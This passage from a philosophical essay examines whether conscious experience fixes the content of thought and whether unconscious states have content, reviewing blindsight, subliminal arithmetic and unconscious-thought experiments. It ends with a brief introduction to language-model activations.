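Pautz points out that the argument, if sound, counts against physicalism about consciousness. Suppose that the experience of thinking that two plus two is four were simply a brain state. By the third premise, this experience fixes the content of the thought, so a physical state would fix the content. But the second premise, if it covers all physical facts, implies that no physical state does. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point, and adds that dualism follows from the claim that the physical facts leave content unsettled, not merely from the idea that content comes from experience. Graham, Horgan and Tienson recognised that their position might amount to dualism.

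They could avoid this by saying that the second premise excludes only physical facts that are not themselves facts about experience. Pautz replies with a dilemma. If the experience is a state of the brain considered apart from its surroundings, no general rule seems to lead from patterns of firing alone to numbers or shapes. If it is a functional state, which involves the brain's relations to behaviour and to the world, the theory appeals to the same facts as Lewis's or Fodor's and has the same trouble with rabbits and quus. Adding that some of these states feel like something does not solve the problem. Kriegel is attracted to a view of this second kind.

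If the experience is neither of these, then some basic law or necessity must connect certain brain states with thoughts about plus rather than quus. Philosophers call such connections "danglers" because they don't follow from the rest of science. Pautz thinks that having so many of them is a strong but not conclusive reason to reject the view. His own view of the senses has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because it too includes contents that the physical facts don't explain.

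Physicalists conclude that one of the premises must be false. They think there is good evidence that everything in the mind depends on the brain and that physical events have physical causes, and they would rather give up a claim about what thinking feels like than either of these. Neander also objects that on the dualist's view a thought is simply about what it is about, and "there is no how to it". Defenders of the argument reject physicalism instead, because they are more certain that they can think about rabbits than they are of any theory about what the universe is made of. If physicalism can't account for such thoughts, they say, physicalists must either keep promising a theory they have failed to produce or agree with Quine that there is no fact about what anyone is thinking.

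Neither side can refute the other just by pointing to this consequence, because they disagree about which belief is more secure. The physicalist's position seems somewhat stronger at present, since the second premise goes far beyond what anyone has shown, and the first premise could be true even if something other than experience makes thoughts determinate. But physicalists who accept the first premise still have to explain what that something is. If they answer that it is the brain processes behind conscious thoughts, they also have to say whether similar unconscious processes could do the same.

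## What content unconscious states have if experience fixes content

A woman goes to bed stuck on a crossword clue and wakes up with the answer. It is natural to say that she went on thinking about the clue in her sleep. But she had no experience of thinking about it, so this is hard to accept for anyone who holds that experience gives thoughts their content. Three claims conflict:

1. A state has content only if experience constitutes that content.
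2. All experience is conscious.
3. Some unconscious states have content.

In *Unconscious Thought*, a chapter of his 2024 book, Pitt discusses the conflict between the claim that experience fixes content and the claim that unconscious states have content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names three ways to resolve it: unconscious states derive their content from conscious ones (derivativism), they have no content (eliminativism), or some experience is unconscious (inflationism). Pitt thinks derivativism cannot work.

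### Borrowed content

Printed words are the usual example of derived content. On most views, they mean something only because people use them to express thoughts. Perhaps unconscious states also get their content from their relations to conscious thoughts.

Galen Strawson once suggested that the relation is historical. Suppose a man reads on Monday that his train now leaves at six, and on Tuesday he sets off early without thinking about it. On this view, the state that makes him set off is about the train because conscious understanding helped produce it. This gives the state a fairly definite content if it comes from a single conscious thought. But whatever happened in the sleeping woman's brain came from hundreds of conscious thoughts about the clue and about other words, and none of them was the thought that the answer is "heron". It is hard to see how such a history could pick out that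 content.

Pitt objects even to the simple case. A conscious cause could give a state content only by giving it a property sufficient for content. If an unconscious state can have such a property, content doesn't require consciousness, and there seems to be no reason why only conscious thoughts could supply that property.

Horgan and Graham look instead at how a state fits in with the rest of a person's mind. Suppose someone consciously thinks of the sum 17 + 25, and a moment later the answer 42 comes to her. Horgan and Graham call these two thoughts "anchor points". An unconscious state between them has whatever content makes the whole sequence reasonable. Unlike Searle's dispositional account, this proposal covers deeply repressed beliefs that could never become conscious. But the unconscious state in the example could mean that 7 + 5 is 12, so there is a 1 to carry, or that 17 + 20 is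 37, so there is still 5 to add, since both lead sensibly from the question to the answer. Her mistakes might help us decide. If she sometimes answers 32, she is probably forgetting to carry. However, her mistakes would not show whether she was trying to add or to compute a function like quus with a higher limit. Horgan and Graham recognise that their need for a unique interpretation is a problem. According to Vitasovic (2016), in *Unconscious Content*, they favour this proposal but don't argue for it.

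Kriegel thinks that unconscious states get their content from an ideal interpreter. He agrees with Dennett that an unconscious state has the content we would ascribe to it in order to explain and predict behaviour, but unlike Dennett, he also thinks that the interpreter's own conscious thoughts get their content from experience. This prevents a regress in which every interpretation needs another to give it content. On his definition, an unconscious state can have content even if nobody actually interprets it. It has a certain content if and only if some possible ideal interpreter, in some possible conditions, would respond to it with the conscious thought that it has that content.

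Kriegel's definition allows a state to have too many contents. If one ideal interpreter would take the state in the woman's brain to be about herons and another would take it to be about wading birds in general, it has both contents. Pitt points out that a state's contents might even contradict each other. Kriegel could require all ideal interpreters to agree, but then a state would have one content only if something other than the interpreter had already singled it out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, an ideal interpreter is perfectly rational and knows all the facts except the derived contents themselves. If those facts support two contents equally well, such an interpreter would not choose between them.

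Pautz gives the person's own experience a larger role. In his example, Karl reaches for something round. His behaviour makes sense if he wants a round thing and believes that there is one in front of him, but it makes just as much sense if he wants a saucer of mud and believes that he is reaching for one. David Lewis, whose theory Pautz adapts, excluded the mud interpretation with a principle of humanity, according to which people tend to have reasonable desires and to believe what is reasonable given their evidence. Pautz objects that Lewis never explained what gives Karl his evidence. Pautz thinks that Karl's visual experience of something round provides it, and he takes the content of that experience as basic. The experience makes it reasonable for Karl to believe that there is something round in front of him, and this helps to make it true that he does believe it.

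Lewis treated his preference for natural contents as part of the same principle, and Pautz uses this preference to exclude quus. Zombies have no experiences and therefore no evidence, so nothing would exclude even the saucer of mud. Pautz concludes that if zombies had beliefs at all, their content would be massively indeterminate.

This seems the most promising account of borrowed content, because it explains why experience should matter to a belief that is not itself an experience. But Pautz admits he has not explained what makes one interpretation of a person better than another, and if two interpretations tie for best, the content is still unsettled. His account also suits standing beliefs better than unconscious thoughts. The woman's past experience may make it reasonable for her to believe that herons are birds, but it gives her no more reason to be thinking about them at three in the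 morning than at four.

Pitt objects to all these proposals, and to Smithies's view that a belief inherits its content from the judgements it can produce. He thinks that content belongs to an experience in itself, as hurting belongs to a pain, and that no relation to something else could give a state such a property. Treating a man as if he were in pain might let us predict his behaviour, but it would not put him in pain. Pitt accepts that even printed words have no meaning, and that only our experience of them does. Vitasovic agrees that appealing to derived content means abandoning the theory that experience constitutes content.

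The objection is decisive if all content is like pain, but some properties do depend on relations. A banknote really is worth ten pounds, and it has that value because of what people will exchange for it. Kriegel can say that unconscious states have content through their relations to other things, as banknotes have value, and that only experiences have content in themselves, as pains hurt in themselves. Pautz rejects the premise of Pitt's argument, because he doesn't think that experience alone constitutes the content of even conscious beliefs. Still, content that depends on relations may not be enough for thought, since the sleeping woman could not accept or reject whatever an interpreter might find in her brain.

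### Encodings without content

If he had to choose, Pitt would say that unconscious states have no content. He draws an analogy with a computer's hard drive. The photographs people say are stored there are only encodings, which a suitable program and a screen can turn into pictures. A different program might turn the same encodings into music. Like a cake recipe, an encoding can be used to produce something it doesn't contain. Pitt suggests that some unconscious brain states likewise encode conscious thoughts but have no content themselves.

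A computer can still process encodings in a way that respects what they encode. A program that colours a black and white photograph changes only the encoding, and no colour appears until the screen displays the result. Similarly, a program can take encodings of "if p then q" and "p" and produce an encoding of "q". Pitt denies that this is inference, because an inference goes from one content to another. He would say that something similar happened to the woman with the crossword. Years of solving clues had trained processes in her brain, which produced an encoding of the answer during the night. That encoding became a thought only when she woke up.

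Pitt needs this training because he thinks that evolution by itself could not have produced encodings that distinguish triangular from trilateral, as conscious thought does. So conscious thought must help to organise the brain. His example is someone learning formal logic, in which "if p then q" counts as true whenever p is false. She finds this odd and has to keep reminding herself of the rule. After enough practice, she reads "If Paris is in Spain, then pigs can fly" and immediately thinks that it is true. Her encodings of the rule and of the false first half have together produced an encoding of the conclusion. They did so entirely through their physical properties, but they are connected in this way because of the content of her earlier conscious thoughts.

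This explains well how a skill can become automatic, but it is less clear whether it explains the difference between triangular and trilateral. If thinking about angles leaves a different trace in the brain from thinking about sides, a physicalist can ask why that physical difference should not help explain the difference in content. If the traces are the same, the encodings are no more fine-grained than evolution could have made them. Pitt says nobody understands how conscious thoughts affect the brain. That may be true, but his account requires them to affect it in ways that match their exact content.

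A more common objection is that explanations in terms of unconscious content succeed because the content is real. For example, psychologists who explain the railway-track illusion by what the visual system represents correctly predict that the illusion will weaken without the converging rails. Coleman (2022), in *Intentionality, Qualia, and the Stream of Unconsciousness*, makes a similar point about reasoning. Freud observed that people's conscious thoughts do not fully account for their conclusions and actions, so something unconscious has to fill the gaps. If these unconscious states have no real content, Coleman does not see how they could combine with conscious thoughts in a single chain of reasoning.

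Horgan and Graham suggest that as-if content may explain behaviour just as well as real content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Graham, Horgan and Tienson, and Mendelovici, think this fits cognitive science better than Searle supposed. All sides agree that unconscious states have causes and effects, that they track things in the world, and that it is useful to treat them as if they represented those things.

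Pitt's comparison helps show why this might be enough. Suppose the sky in a printed photograph is too dark, and someone explains that the program darkened the sky. This is a good explanation, even though the program only lowered some numbers, because the numbers correspond to parts of the picture in a regular way. Likewise, the success of psychology is good evidence that brain states correspond in a regular way to things such as distances, but not that they have the kind of content conscious thoughts have.

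However, the comparison doesn't show that the encodings lack content. There is no patch of blue on the hard drive, but a representation need not have the properties it represents, just as the word "red" is usually printed in black. Many philosophers would say that the numbers represent how dark the sky was, because they correspond to it and the computer uses them accordingly. The numbers could represent this even if another program could turn them into music, since the same sound can be a word with different meanings in two languages. The comparison supports Pitt only if we already agree that a state must have its content in itself, rather than because of how something uses it.

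The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the dispute about standing beliefs may be partly terminological. Most of the philosophers involved agree that such a belief is a disposition to have certain experiences, but disagree about whether to say it has content. The dispute about the sleeping woman seems less terminological, because it matters whether she reached a conclusion during the night or only when she woke up. On Pitt's preferred view, no thinking took place until she woke up.

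### Experience that nobody is aware of

Coleman thinks that the qualities we know from experience can also occur without anyone being aware of them. This follows from his views that mental states essentially have content, that content depends on these qualities, and that some mental states are unconscious. He borrows Leopold Stubenberg's comparison of these qualities to the colours on a reel of film, which are there even when the projector is off.

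Many philosophers think that felt qualities cannot exist without consciousness. Strawson says that they can no more do so than a bend in a branch can exist without the branch. Coleman replies that things other than branches can bend, and that Strawson is assuming that only conscious states have felt qualities. Siewert argues that experiences of yellow and blue differ in how things look to someone, and that unconscious states could not differ in that way. Coleman agrees that unconscious states could not differ in how things look, but he thinks that a look consists of a quality together with someone's awareness of it, and that the quality could occur without the awareness.

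These replies are fair, but they show only that the arguments against unconscious qualities are weak. Coleman's positive argument will persuade people who are more confident that unconscious thoughts exist than that experience must be conscious. Pitt can accept that content depends on felt qualities and conclude that there are no unconscious thoughts.

If there were such qualities, an unconscious thought could have determinate content in the same way that a conscious one does. It is hard to know, though, whether a state has them. Coleman allows us to identify a quality either by what it is like when we are aware of it or by its functional role, such as its part in telling colours apart. An experimenter could look for that role in an unconscious state. But if having the role were enough for having the quality, functional facts would fix the content, and the argument from determinacy depends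 on the premise that they cannot.

Pitt looks for evidence in blindsight, where people respond to things they say they cannot see, and in ordinary colour vision. Suppose three coloured chips have hues of 10, 11 and 12 on some scale, and a man can see a difference only if it is at least 2. The chips at 10 and 11 look the same to him, and so do those at 11 and 12, but those at 10 and 12 look different. Pitt argues that if the man's experiences of the first and second chips had exactly the same colour quality, and so did his experiences of the second and third, then his experiences of the first and third would have the same quality too. They do not, so at least one neighbouring pair of experiences must differ in a way that he is not conscious of.

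A simpler explanation is that the middle chip looks slightly different depending on which neighbour the viewer compares it with. The viewer would then have two experiences of the chip, each exactly as it seems. Pitt replies that at least one of these appearances must differ from the experience's real quality, but this assumes that a single experience with a fixed quality underlies both. He admits that his evidence is suggestive, not conclusive. Even if it were conclusive, it would establish only an unnoticed difference in shade, which is very different from an unconscious thought about herons.

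Pitt also suggests that a state might be conscious in itself but not for the person whose state it is. Suppose surgeons connect Penelope's brain to Tom's, so that her conscious beliefs and desires sometimes cause his actions. Tom is not aware of her thoughts, but we would have to mention them to explain what he does. The surgeons then put her brain into his skull beside his own or, in another version, replace half of his brain with half of hers. Tom is now like a split-brain patient, who seems to have two centres of consciousness, both of which we count as the patient's own. Pitt concludes that Penelope's thoughts would in some sense be Tom's, because they explain what he does. He thinks ordinary brains may also contain conscious thoughts that their owners are unaware of.

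Such thoughts would be determinate, but Penelope, rather than Tom, would be the one who could judge them true or false. Her thoughts affect Tom's behaviour, but that does not seem enough to make them his, since his friends' thoughts affect it too. Vitasovic's objection to an earlier version of Pitt's view was that an experience needs a subject, someone for whom it is like something. Pitt now says that if she is right, there may be other subjects in our heads, and if she is wrong, there may be experiences that belong to no one. People ordinarily mean neither of these when they say that a woman solved a clue in her sleep, and Pitt gives no evidence that either occurs in ordinary brains.

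Unconscious experience would also not account for the content of most beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports no known defender of the view that a standing belief, such as the belief that monkeys like bananas, feels like anything while the person who holds it is thinking about something else.

### One indeterminate worldview

Crane (2017), in *The Unity of Unconsciousness*, argues that unconscious states have a different and less determinate kind of content than conscious thoughts. He asks how many beliefs a person has. If each belief were a separate state with its own content, there should be an answer, as there is for the number of hairs on her head, but any particular number seems absurd. Crane concludes that a person has one overall picture of the world, which he calls her "worldview". When we say that she believes something, we are giving a simplified model of part of this worldview,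 much as Rutherford used the solar system as a simplified model of the atom.

Crane describes three people on Westminster Bridge who all believe the building they are looking at is the British Parliament. Alice is an expert on the constitution, Bert thinks "British" means "English", and Carol does not distinguish Parliament from the government. They would draw such different conclusions from the belief that it is hard to find a single state they share. On Crane's view, we can still truly say that all three have the belief, because in saying so we pick out something their worldviews have in common and ignore the rest.

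Crane also develops an example of Dennett's about Sam, an art critic who praises his son's mediocre paintings. In Crane's version, Sam can secretly nominate artists for an important prize, and he leaves his son out. He may not really think his son is a great artist, or he may think so but be too scrupulous to favour him. Crane thinks there may be no answer, because Sam has too many conflicting dispositions for any one sentence to capture. If Sam asks himself what he believes and decides that the paintings are poor, he is partly discovering his opinion and partly making up his mind, and his conscious judgement is more determinate than the worldview it came from.

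Crane therefore accepts unconscious content, which he thinks psychology uses without difficulty. He rejects unconscious thoughts because he holds that beliefs are always unconscious and thinking is always conscious. His account describes muddled people like Sam well, but the examples only weakly support the claim that unconscious content is indeterminate. Sam seems to be a case of Schwitzgebel's in-between believing, in which the content of the belief is clear. Alice, Bert and Carol might each have a definite belief that a short description leaves out.

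In *The Relationship Between Conscious and Unconscious Intentionality*, Majeed draws a similar distinction, which he takes from William Child. A young girl may call her own sisters "sister" without knowing that other people can have sisters. No simple sentence captures what she believes when she calls Katy her sister, but there may be a complicated fact about what she believes. In other cases, several descriptions of a person's beliefs explain everything the person does equally well. Majeed points out that one of them could still be correct, unless believing something just is being best interpreted as believing it. So he thinks Crane has to accept this view of belief. Crane does not accept it for conscious thought, because he holds that conscious acts of interpretation have content without anyone interpreting them.

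Crane then needs some other reason to think that conscious thoughts are determinate. The only reason Majeed finds is that putting a belief into words makes it more precise. This would apply to conscious thought in general only if people literally thought in words. Introspection suggests that thinking often involves words, but does not show that thoughts consist of words. Some thinking seems to involve no words, as when a mechanic tries to work out what is wrong with an engine. Majeed concludes that if Crane is right about unconscious belief, conscious thought is probably indeterminate in a similar way.

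Majeed seems right that Crane has not explained the difference. Words would not be enough to explain it, because Quine's problem arises for them as well. If Sam says that the paintings are poor, this may settle whether he believes it, but saying "rabbit" cannot settle whether someone is thinking of rabbits or of undetached rabbit parts. However, it doesn't follow that conscious thought is indeterminate. Majeed mentions Pitt's view that the feel of a thought is enough to make it determinate. Someone could combine that view with Crane's view of unconscious belief, but would then have to defend the claim that thoughts have such a feel.

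## Experiments on unconscious perception and reasoning

Whether the woman worked on her crossword clue in her sleep is partly an experimental question. Psychologists have tried to show that people can see, add, deduce and weigh up a choice without being aware of it. But a state can affect what someone does without being a thought. It might only track a feature, as the frog's state tracks small dark things, or belong to a learned association, as when hearing "salt" makes someone ready for "pepper". Only a state whose content is a proposition that the person combines with others to reach a new conclusion would be much evidence of unconscious thought, so each result raises the question of whether something simpler would explain it.

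### How to tell whether someone was aware

In most of these experiments, experimenters look for a sign that the brain processed a hidden stimulus and check that people were unaware of it. The sign might be that people read the number 2 aloud slightly faster after a hidden sum whose answer is 2, a kind of effect psychologists call priming. To check awareness, experimenters may ask people how clearly they saw the stimulus, or make them choose between two answers, such as whether a hidden digit was odd or even, so that guessing would be right half the time.

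People's reports can understate their awareness. Someone who glimpsed something faint may say she saw nothing because she isn't sure. *The Unconscious Mind Worry* (Krickel, 2022) discusses this difficulty, which the philosopher Ian Phillips calls the problem of the criterion. In *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, Tal and Mudrik (2024) flashed one of two words between masking patterns. When people said they had seen nothing, they still picked the right word about 58% of the time.

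A forced-choice task is a stricter measure of awareness, but a weak statistical test can miss the awareness that the task reveals. In *Increasing power for detecting awareness*, Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026) simulated groups in which a quarter of the participants were slightly aware. In a group of 20, five people would get 56.4% of the answers right on average and the other fifteen would get 50%. The group would average 51.6%, which is easy to mistake for guessing. A weak test usually makes an effect harder to find, but here it can produce a false one, because the experimenters attribute to unconscious processing what a few people consciously saw. Lublinsky and colleagues also reanalysed 79 effects from 15 papers, and in some cases their more sensitive tests detected awareness that the usual tests had missed.

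Experimenters who use a strict measure and insist on chance performance may also make the opposite mistake, throwing out genuine cases of unconscious perception. Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024), in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception*, argue that a stimulus people aren't aware of can still nudge them towards the right answer, in which case doing better than chance doesn't prove awareness.

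Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025), in *Studying unconscious processing*, tried to find common ground among researchers with different theories. They made ten recommendations and listed nine unresolved issues. Phillips, in *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, welcomes the recommendations but thinks researchers would still disagree even if they all followed them. This seems right at least about forced choices, since more data won't settle whether a correct guess is itself a sign of awareness.

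### Blindsight

Damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, can leave someone blind in part of the visual field. In the 1970s, the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues tested a patient with such damage, known as DB. They flashed lights in his blind area and asked him to guess where each one was. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* reports that his eye movements matched the positions of the lights only weakly, but his pointing matched them very clearly, especially when the lights were large. He could also tell an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance.

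Researchers call this ability blindsight. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, some patients report no awareness at all, while others have a non-visual sense of the stimulus. Some can also grasp objects in the blind area or walk around obstacles without prompting, so blindsight is less likely to be just a product of forced guessing.

Sceptics think that these patients see consciously but very poorly. *The nature of blindsight* sets out the view that their experience is so degraded that they do not count it as seeing. Some patients do better when experimenters ask them to say when they are "aware" of a signal rather than when they "see" it. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, obtained the usual blindsight results with patient GR, but a further experiment led them to conclude that GR's vision was conscious and severely degraded. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi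 (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested patient SL on orientation, colour, contrast and motion, and found that whether she appeared to have blindsight or degraded conscious vision depended on how they measured her awareness. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) reports that blindsight seems to disappear when patients can rate their experience on a scale, such as one running from none through weak to clear.

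Evidence also suggests that blindsight is not just weak normal vision. *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception* mentions stimuli that patients handle better on their blind side than on their normal side. It also describes exclusion tasks, in which people must avoid the answer the stimulus suggests. In blindsight, but not in normal vision, the task becomes harder when the stimulus contrasts more strongly with its background.

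Blindsight research relies heavily on single patients, who may differ from one another. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (December 2025) tested eight people with this kind of blindness. All eight sometimes reported seeing or otherwise sensing something in the blind area, four of them on more than a tenth of trials. *Voxel-Based Lesion–Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia* (January 2025), the largest blindsight study to use a single method, found that residual vision was most closely associated with one stretch of the nerve fibres that carry visual signals to the cortex, near an area that responds to motion. This may explain why some patients have more residual vision than others, but it does not show whether that vision is conscious. Much of blindsight is probably degraded conscious vision, though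 the exclusion results are hard to explain that way.

Even if blindsight is entirely unconscious, a state that tracks a feature would be enough to explain it. DB could point at a light if something in his brain tracked its position and guided his hand. The exclusion results suggest that such a state doesn't enter into reasoning. Performance got worse as the stimulus got stronger, whereas someone who could think "It was at the top, so I must say the bottom" should have done better.

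A similar question arises about people with undamaged brains. Krickel describes an experiment in which men judged the tilt of a striped patch more accurately when it appeared where a hidden picture of a naked woman had just been, and less accurately when the picture had been of a naked man. Ned Block takes this as evidence of unconscious perception. Phillips objects that the pictures may have drawn or repelled attention by something like a reflex, in which case the state involved belongs to the visual system and not to the person. Krickel replies that Phillips's test for what belongs to the person, availability to a "central coordinating agency", is unclear. That complaint is fair, but a state that tracks certain shapes and attracts attention would explain the result whether it belongs to the person or to the visual system.

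### Hidden phrases and sums

Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012) made much stronger claims in *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*. They used continuous flash suppression, which presents a still image to one eye and rapidly changing patterns to the other. The patterns can keep the image out of awareness for a second or more.

In the first experiment, 31 people pressed a key as soon as any part of a hidden phrase became visible. They responded to nonsensical phrases such as "I ironed coffee" after 939 milliseconds on average, and to sensible ones such as "I ironed clothes" after 959. In another experiment, with 21 people, the difference was about 49 milliseconds. In two more, unpleasant phrases such as "black eye" became visible sooner than neutral ones, although neither "black" nor "eye" is unpleasant by itself.

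These results don't require anyone to have understood a sentence unconsciously. Sklar and colleagues acknowledge that nonsensical phrases may emerge sooner just because their words are only weakly associated. They think this can't explain the result for "black eye". But people have seen that phrase many times and may have learned to associate the whole of it with injury, much as they associate a single word with its meaning.

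The arithmetic experiments are harder to explain by association. In one of them, people read a number aloud after seeing a hidden problem such as 9 − 3 − 4. They read the number faster when it was the answer to the problem, by an estimated 15 milliseconds for someone whose awareness score was exactly at chance. Few people have memorised the answer to 9 − 3 − 4, so this looks like calculation. But there was no such effect for additions, even though people find them easier. Sklar and colleagues reported an effect of addition in a later experiment with 33 people. Participants made mistakes on 3.2% of visible sums that had the same answer as a hidden one, and on 4.4% of the others.

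The subtraction result depends on a small and heavily selected group. Of the 42 participants, Sklar and colleagues excluded 21 who did better than chance on a test of awareness and four more who reported some awareness, which left 17. David Shanks argued in *Regressive research* (2017) that selecting people this way can produce a false effect. The awareness test had 64 questions with two possible answers each, so a person needed about 40 right to do significantly better than chance. Someone whose true accuracy was 60% would score 38.4 on average and would fall short of 40 about three times in five. The remaining group is therefore likely to include some people who were aware but scored low by chance, and their scores would tend to rise if they took the test again.

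Sklar and colleagues had tried to address such worries by estimating the effect for someone who scored exactly at chance. But a chance score on a short test doesn't show that a person's real ability is at chance, so the estimate has the same problem. In a second subtraction experiment, the 30 people who remained did better than chance as a group, though those with higher awareness scores showed less priming.

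Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. Retraction Watch's *Can we do math unconsciously?* (2017) reports that a coding error led to the retraction of the first direct replication, by Karpinski and colleagues, who found no unconscious arithmetic in their data after correcting the error. It also quotes Pieter Moors, who reanalysed the original data with Guido Hesselmann and found the evidence "much weaker than we thought". FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, lists a 2018 paper by Karpinski and colleagues as a successful replication because it found a weak effect for subtraction.

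In 2012, François Ric and Dominique Muller reported a related finding, that people could follow a hidden instruction to add two hidden digits. After the instruction "add" and the digits 2 and 3, people were quicker to recognise 5 as a number, but not when the hidden instruction was different. Tal and Mudrik tested this more thoroughly. They set their methods before collecting data, used three times as many trials, and analysed 126 people in each of two experiments, compared with 32 in the original. Neither experiment showed the effect, and in both, the reaction times were about seven times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. The effect was absent in the second experiment even though many people were partly aware of the hidden words and digits.

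The evidence is stronger for simpler effects of hidden numbers. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* describes experiments by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues in which people judged whether a visible number was larger or smaller than 5. They answered faster when a hidden number was on the same side of 5 as the visible one, even if one was a digit and the other a word. A state that tracked only a digit's shape would not explain this, but learned associations between numerals and amounts would.

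Memory could also account for unconscious addition of two digits, if it occurs. According to *Activation of the intermediate sum in intentional and automatic calculations*, people who see 4 + 3 take longer to say that 7 was not one of the digits, although nobody asked them to add. Years of practice have presumably linked the pair to its sum. The subtraction effect, if real, would need at least two learned steps, from 9 − 3 to 6 and from 6 − 4 to 2. Even so, a chain of learned steps is not a belief that 9 − 3 − 4 is 2.

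### A hidden premise

Carlo Reverberi and colleagues (2012) looked for unconscious deduction. Banks (2021), in *Mechanisms of Unconscious Thought*, explains that they showed people one premise of an argument, flashed the other too briefly for them to see, and then asked for a judgement about a visible number. Suppose someone reads "If there is a 3, there is an 8", and a 3 then appears without her noticing. If she responds faster to an 8, she may have deduced that there is an 8. Reverberi and colleagues found an effect of this kind for arguments of the form "if p then q; p; so q", but not for any of the more complex arguments they tried.

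This is probably the most interesting of the positive results, because nobody has a lifelong association between 3 and 8. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would count this kind of step as a bare inferential transition. But reading the conditional might set up a temporary association from 3 to 8, which the hidden 3 then activates. That would explain why the effect is limited to the simplest argument, in which the hidden premise leads straight to the conclusion. Someone who unconsciously accepted both premises might be expected to manage at least some of the other arguments.

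Banks concludes from research on reasoning, judgement and creativity that unconscious processes can do a great deal with familiar material, but are not sufficient when a task requires people to combine concepts in new ways. He attributes what they can do to practised routines, associations with reward, and the spread of activation from one idea to related ones. On this view, the sleeping woman might have found "heron" because the words in the clue activated related words in her memory, without her considering whether "heron" was the answer.

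### Choosing after a distraction

The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis claimed that unconscious thought is better than conscious thought at complex choices but worse at simple ones. Lennon, in *Are Phenomenal Theories of Thought Chauvinistic?*, describes an experiment by Dijksterhuis and two colleagues in which people read about several possible roommates. One group then thought carefully about the choice for a few minutes, while another solved anagrams. The anagram group tended to choose better, for example by picking the person with more good qualities. According to Dijksterhuis, such results occur because people continue to weigh up the options unconsciously while they are doing something else.

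Other psychologists soon questioned this. *What Should Be the Roles of Conscious States and Brain States* lists three critical papers from 2009, which reported failures to replicate the effect and suggested that people form a sound impression of the options as they first read about them. Being told to deliberate might then worsen their choice, and distraction would seem to help only because it did not disturb that first impression.

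Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks (2015), in *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect*, combined the available studies of medical decisions and found no significant benefit from unconscious thought. Most experimental conditions favoured the hypothesis of no effect. In the same year, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues published a broader meta-analysis and a large replication, which found no reliable advantage for distraction. The earlier positive results came from studies with small samples.

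Some later experiments did find a benefit. *Not Merely Experiential* (2017) reports one even for a logical reasoning problem. *Similar Effects for Resting State and Unconscious Thought* (2018) reports that people who rested chose about as well as people who were distracted, and that both groups chose better than people who deliberated. This result fits the idea that deliberation makes choices worse at least as well as it fits the idea that distraction gives the unconscious time to work. People may also think consciously about the choice while distracted, so *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect* (2021) asked participants what was on their minds.

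The large replication deserves more weight than these smaller studies, so we have little reason to believe the effect is real. If the effect did occur, a learned association between each option and a good or bad feeling would be enough to explain it. A person could come to like one roommate better because each good quality adds to the good feeling, without combining the facts in an inference.

### Lennon's reply

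Even so, critics use these experiments against the view Lennon defends, that a thought is an experience whose feel at least partly determines what it is about. They say this view is chauvinistic because it excludes states that really are thoughts. They argue that unconscious thought best explains why distracted people choose better, so the view must be false.

Lennon answers by distinguishing thinking, which is a process, from thoughts, which are states. Dijksterhuis himself defined unconscious thought as a process, and someone who believes every thought is conscious can accept that some processes leading from one thought to another are unconscious. But Lennon recognises that this can't be the whole answer. If a person unconsciously moves from preferring roommate A to preferring roommate B, the process seems to need unconscious states with those contents to work on.

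Lennon responds that these are intentional states but not thoughts. They are like a father's standing beliefs that it is Wednesday and that he collects his son early on Wednesdays. Without any conscious thought, these beliefs may lead him to believe that he must collect his son early today. If a student then asks to meet him that afternoon, he consciously thinks that he must collect his son early. On Lennon's account, an unconscious state derives its content from the conscious judgement it is disposed to produce, so the state that favours roommate B has the content that B is best.

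This reply shows that the experiments don't refute the view. They measure people's choices, which don't reveal whether the state that led to a choice was a thought or something that shares a thought's content. But Lennon has to explain how derived content could help to produce the change of preference. If the state means that B is best only because of a judgement it has yet to cause, it is hard to see how that meaning could explain what the state did before the judgement. Lennon could attribute the change to the state's physical properties, as Pitt does with the effects of encodings, but then it is unclear why we should call the change an inference. It would also have been simpler to question the experimental result, which Lennon accepts for the sake of argument.

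### Inference and contents that always occur together

A better experiment on unconscious thought would test whether people can use the same hidden premise in different inferences. Suppose a hidden 3 follows the visible sentence "If there is a 3, there is an 8" on some trials and "If there is a 3, there is no 8" on others. An association between 3 and 8 would prime people for an 8 in both cases. If the hidden 3 instead led people to expect an 8 only after the first sentence, and did so with many other unfamiliar sentences, it would be much harder to deny that they were combining propositions. It would also suggest that the unconscious state meets something like Evans's Generality Constraint. It would not show that the person could consider and reject the hidden premise, and Smithies would say that a zombie could perform equally well.

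Experiments can also rule out some candidate contents. Dehaene and colleagues could test whether people unconsciously represented a digit's shape or the amount it stands for, because a digit and a number word have different shapes but can stand for the same amount. This method works only if one candidate can be present without the other, so researchers couldn't use a hidden picture to find out whether someone unconsciously represents rabbits or undetached rabbit parts.

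Making the picture visible and asking people what they saw doesn't help, because Quine's question applies to their answers too. Behaviour fits both contents equally well whether or not people are conscious of the picture. An experiment could therefore show that an unconscious state can be used in reasoning as freely as a conscious thought, but not that only the conscious thought has a determinate content.

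## What experiments show about the internal states of language models

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can record all of a model's internal states, change any of them, and run the model again on the same text. Psychologists studying people can hide a digit from someone's awareness and time her responses, but they can't replace the state that the digit caused with a different one.

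### Probes, interventions and Harding's conditions

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers. Each layer changes every list a little, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens, so the list for "bank" comes out differently after "river" than after "savings". The numbers in these lists are called the model's activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next.

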